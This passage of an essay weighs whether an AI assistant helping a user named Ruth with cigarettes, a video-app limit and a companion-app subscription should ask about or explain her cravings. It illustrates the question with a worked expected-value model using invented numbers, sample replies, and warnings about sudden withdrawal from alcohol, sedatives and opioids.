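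Chatbots can deliver these methods, but the trials so far are small or measure the wrong thing for Ruth's purposes. Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that conducts a motivational interview with smokers who aren't ready to quit. A week after one conversation, 106 smokers rated their confidence that they could quit 1.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no comparison group, and greater confidence doesn't show that the smokers quit.

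In the trial by Chopra and Haaland's team, which did have comparison groups, drawing out people's own reasons reduced their use less than arguments and practical advice did. Gentle questioning may therefore work less well for someone who has already decided to cut down and mainly needs to know how to block the app. But it helps the assistant find out whether the person has decided.

### A worked example

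Some invented numbers show when it is worth asking. Let p be the chance that the person doesn't endorse the craving. Telling her about its origin is worth G to her if she doesn't endorse it, and costs her C if she does, because it annoys her or leads her to distrust something that she values. Saying nothing scores 0. Then:

value of telling = p × G − (1 − p) × C

If the assistant asks first, it tells only the people whose answers suggest that they would rather not have the craving. Suppose a share s of those who disown it admit this when asked, and a share f of those who are content give an answer that the assistant mistakes for unhappiness. The question itself costs everyone a small annoyance, k:

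value of asking = p × s × G − (1 − p) × f × C − k

If G = 10, C = 5, s = 0.7, f = 0.1, k = 0.5 and p = 0.3, telling is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so it does slightly more harm than good. Asking is worth 2.1 − 0.35 − 0.5 = 1.25.

| Chance the craving is unendorsed | Say nothing | Tell | Ask, then tell if it fits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.25 | Say nothing |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.25 | Ask |
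| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.25 | Tell |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8.5 | 5.75 | Tell |

With these numbers, asking is best when the chance is between about 13 and 53 per cent. In that range the assistant is too unsure to make a claim about the person, but the stakes are high enough to make asking worthwhile. Outside that range, it can guess well enough that a question adds little. The midnight block is some evidence that Ruth has disowned her late-night watching, so an assistant might reasonably put the chance at 50 per cent, where asking is still slightly better than telling.

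The result depends on when the assistant asks. Ruth, in bed at five to midnight, may say she is happy with her videos. If only a fifth of those who disown a craving would admit it at that hour, then at p = 0.3 asking is worth 0.6 − 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.25, slightly worse than silence. Asking about her plans ("is midnight the wrong time?") may get a better answer than asking how she feels, and letting her answer the next afternoon may work better still.

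How often the assistant asks also matters. She benefits from the right answer only once, but loses 0.5 each time it asks. At p = 0.3 the question gains 1.75 before those losses, so asking three times is still barely worthwhile, but asking four times is not. An assistant that can remember her answer should ask only once.

Smoking is different because the fact is worth little to someone like Ruth, who has heard about nicotine many times. Around two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, so p is high, and telling would seem the better choice from the table. If the reminder is worth 1 instead of 10, though, then at p = 0.7 telling scores −0.8 and asking −0.16, and saying nothing is better than either. An offer of practical help could be worth much more. If it is worth 6, asking and then helping scores 2.94 − 0.15 − 0.5, or about 2.3, which is roughly what the findings of Aveyard and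 his colleagues would lead one to expect.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI assistant. The harm from a wrong claim is the hardest to estimate, and it isn't always small. Someone told that a product or her brain explains her behaviour may feel less able to control it, and a lonely person might give up a companion that was doing her good.

### Three replies for Ruth

On Monday, the assistant could write:

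> The petrol station on Canal Street is open until midnight and lists your brand, but you may want to ring first in case they've run out. Many people who smoke would like to stop. If you're one of them, I can go through what helps most, and if not, I won't keep bringing it up.

The reply first gives her what she asked for, then makes one offer that she can ignore. It doesn't mention her brain. Explaining the craving's origin would become useful if she answered that she must love smoking, since she wants a cigarette so badly. The assistant could then tell her that, on one well-supported theory, nicotine can strengthen a craving without making cigarettes any more enjoyable. The theory can't show whether this has happened to her, so the assistant could suggest that she notice how she feels when she finishes a cigarette.

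On Wednesday:

> You can delete the video app's limit or move it to a later time by tapping it in your phone's screen-time settings. Some people want a limit gone as soon as it starts, and others just picked the wrong hour. I can't tell which fits you. Is midnight too early after an evening shift, or have you changed your mind about having a limit?

If Ruth says midnight is too early, the assistant should help her choose another time and say nothing about engineered feeds. If she says she keeps watching until two and regrets it, the app's design becomes relevant. The assistant could explain that autoplay removes the pause in which she might stop, and suggest that she turn it off for two weeks to see whether that makes a difference.

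On Saturday:

> The larger plan removes the daily cap. The company's site lists it at £12 a month, and you can cancel at any time. Before you pay, you could look back at the evenings when you hit the cap and check whether you had already said goodnight. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye in ways that keep people talking. I don't know whether yours does, and you may just enjoy the conversations. I'm also a chatbot made by a company that sells subscriptions, so you may want to keep that in mind.

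The last sentence is there because an assistant has a conflict of interest when it discusses any company's chatbot, since its own maker gains when people use it. By looking back at her chats, she can check what the assistant says for herself.

In all three replies the assistant avoids telling Ruth that she is addicted, that the app is manipulating her or that she doesn't really want what she has asked for. Any of these claims might be true, but the assistant has seen only one message from her, and she is in a much better position to find out.

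### When stopping suddenly is dangerous

Ruth can stop smoking overnight without medical danger, though she may have a miserable few weeks. Someone who drinks heavily every day cannot safely do the same with alcohol, because sudden withdrawal can cause seizures, delirium and death. Suddenly stopping sedatives such as diazepam after regular use carries the same risks.

Explaining a craving's origin can be dangerous if it leads someone to stop suddenly. Suppose a man who drinks a bottle of vodka a day asks which shop is open, and the assistant tells him that his craving comes from changes in his brain and isn't what he really wants. If he believes it and pours the vodka away, he could be in hospital within two days. The assistant should tell him not to stop suddenly, and that a doctor can arrange a supervised withdrawal, often with medicines that make it much safer. If he is already shaking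 badly, confused, seeing things or having seizures, he needs emergency care. Refusing to name a shop also carries a risk, because it might bring on withdrawal.

Other drugs require different warnings. People who stop taking opioids lose their tolerance, so returning to their old dose can be fatal. A Parkinson's patient who learns that a dopamine agonist may be causing his gambling should speak to his doctor before changing the dose, because stopping abruptly can cause severe symptoms.

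### Paternalism and complicity

The replies to Ruth could be called paternalistic, because she asked for a shop and got a remark about smokers. An assistant wouldn't ask someone buying a novel whether she really wanted to read, so the question singles Ruth out, and smokers already hear a lot of this. The objection is partly right. The assistant doesn't override her, since she gets the shop either way, but even a mild question implies that her request needs a second look. This is a reason to make the offer once, keep it short, and drop it if she has said before that she isn't interested. The objection is much weaker on Wednesday, because Ruth herself decided in the spring that she needed a check at midnight.

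The opposite charge is that an assistant that helps is complicit in whatever harm follows. The charge is more serious when the help contributes more to the harm. Directions to a shop contribute very little, since the cigarettes are on sale whether or not the assistant mentions them. The assistant would be far more complicit if it wrote the companion's needy farewells, or talked Ruth into a subscription that earns its own maker money.

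Disclosure is a poor answer to this charge. An assistant that adds a sentence about nicotine before giving directions helps Ruth buy cigarettes just as much as one that gives only the directions. Askell and colleagues worry about a similar mistake, in which a model that must always recommend professional help learns to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The origin of a craving is worth mentioning if Ruth can use the information, but not if the remark would mainly show that the assistant disapproves.
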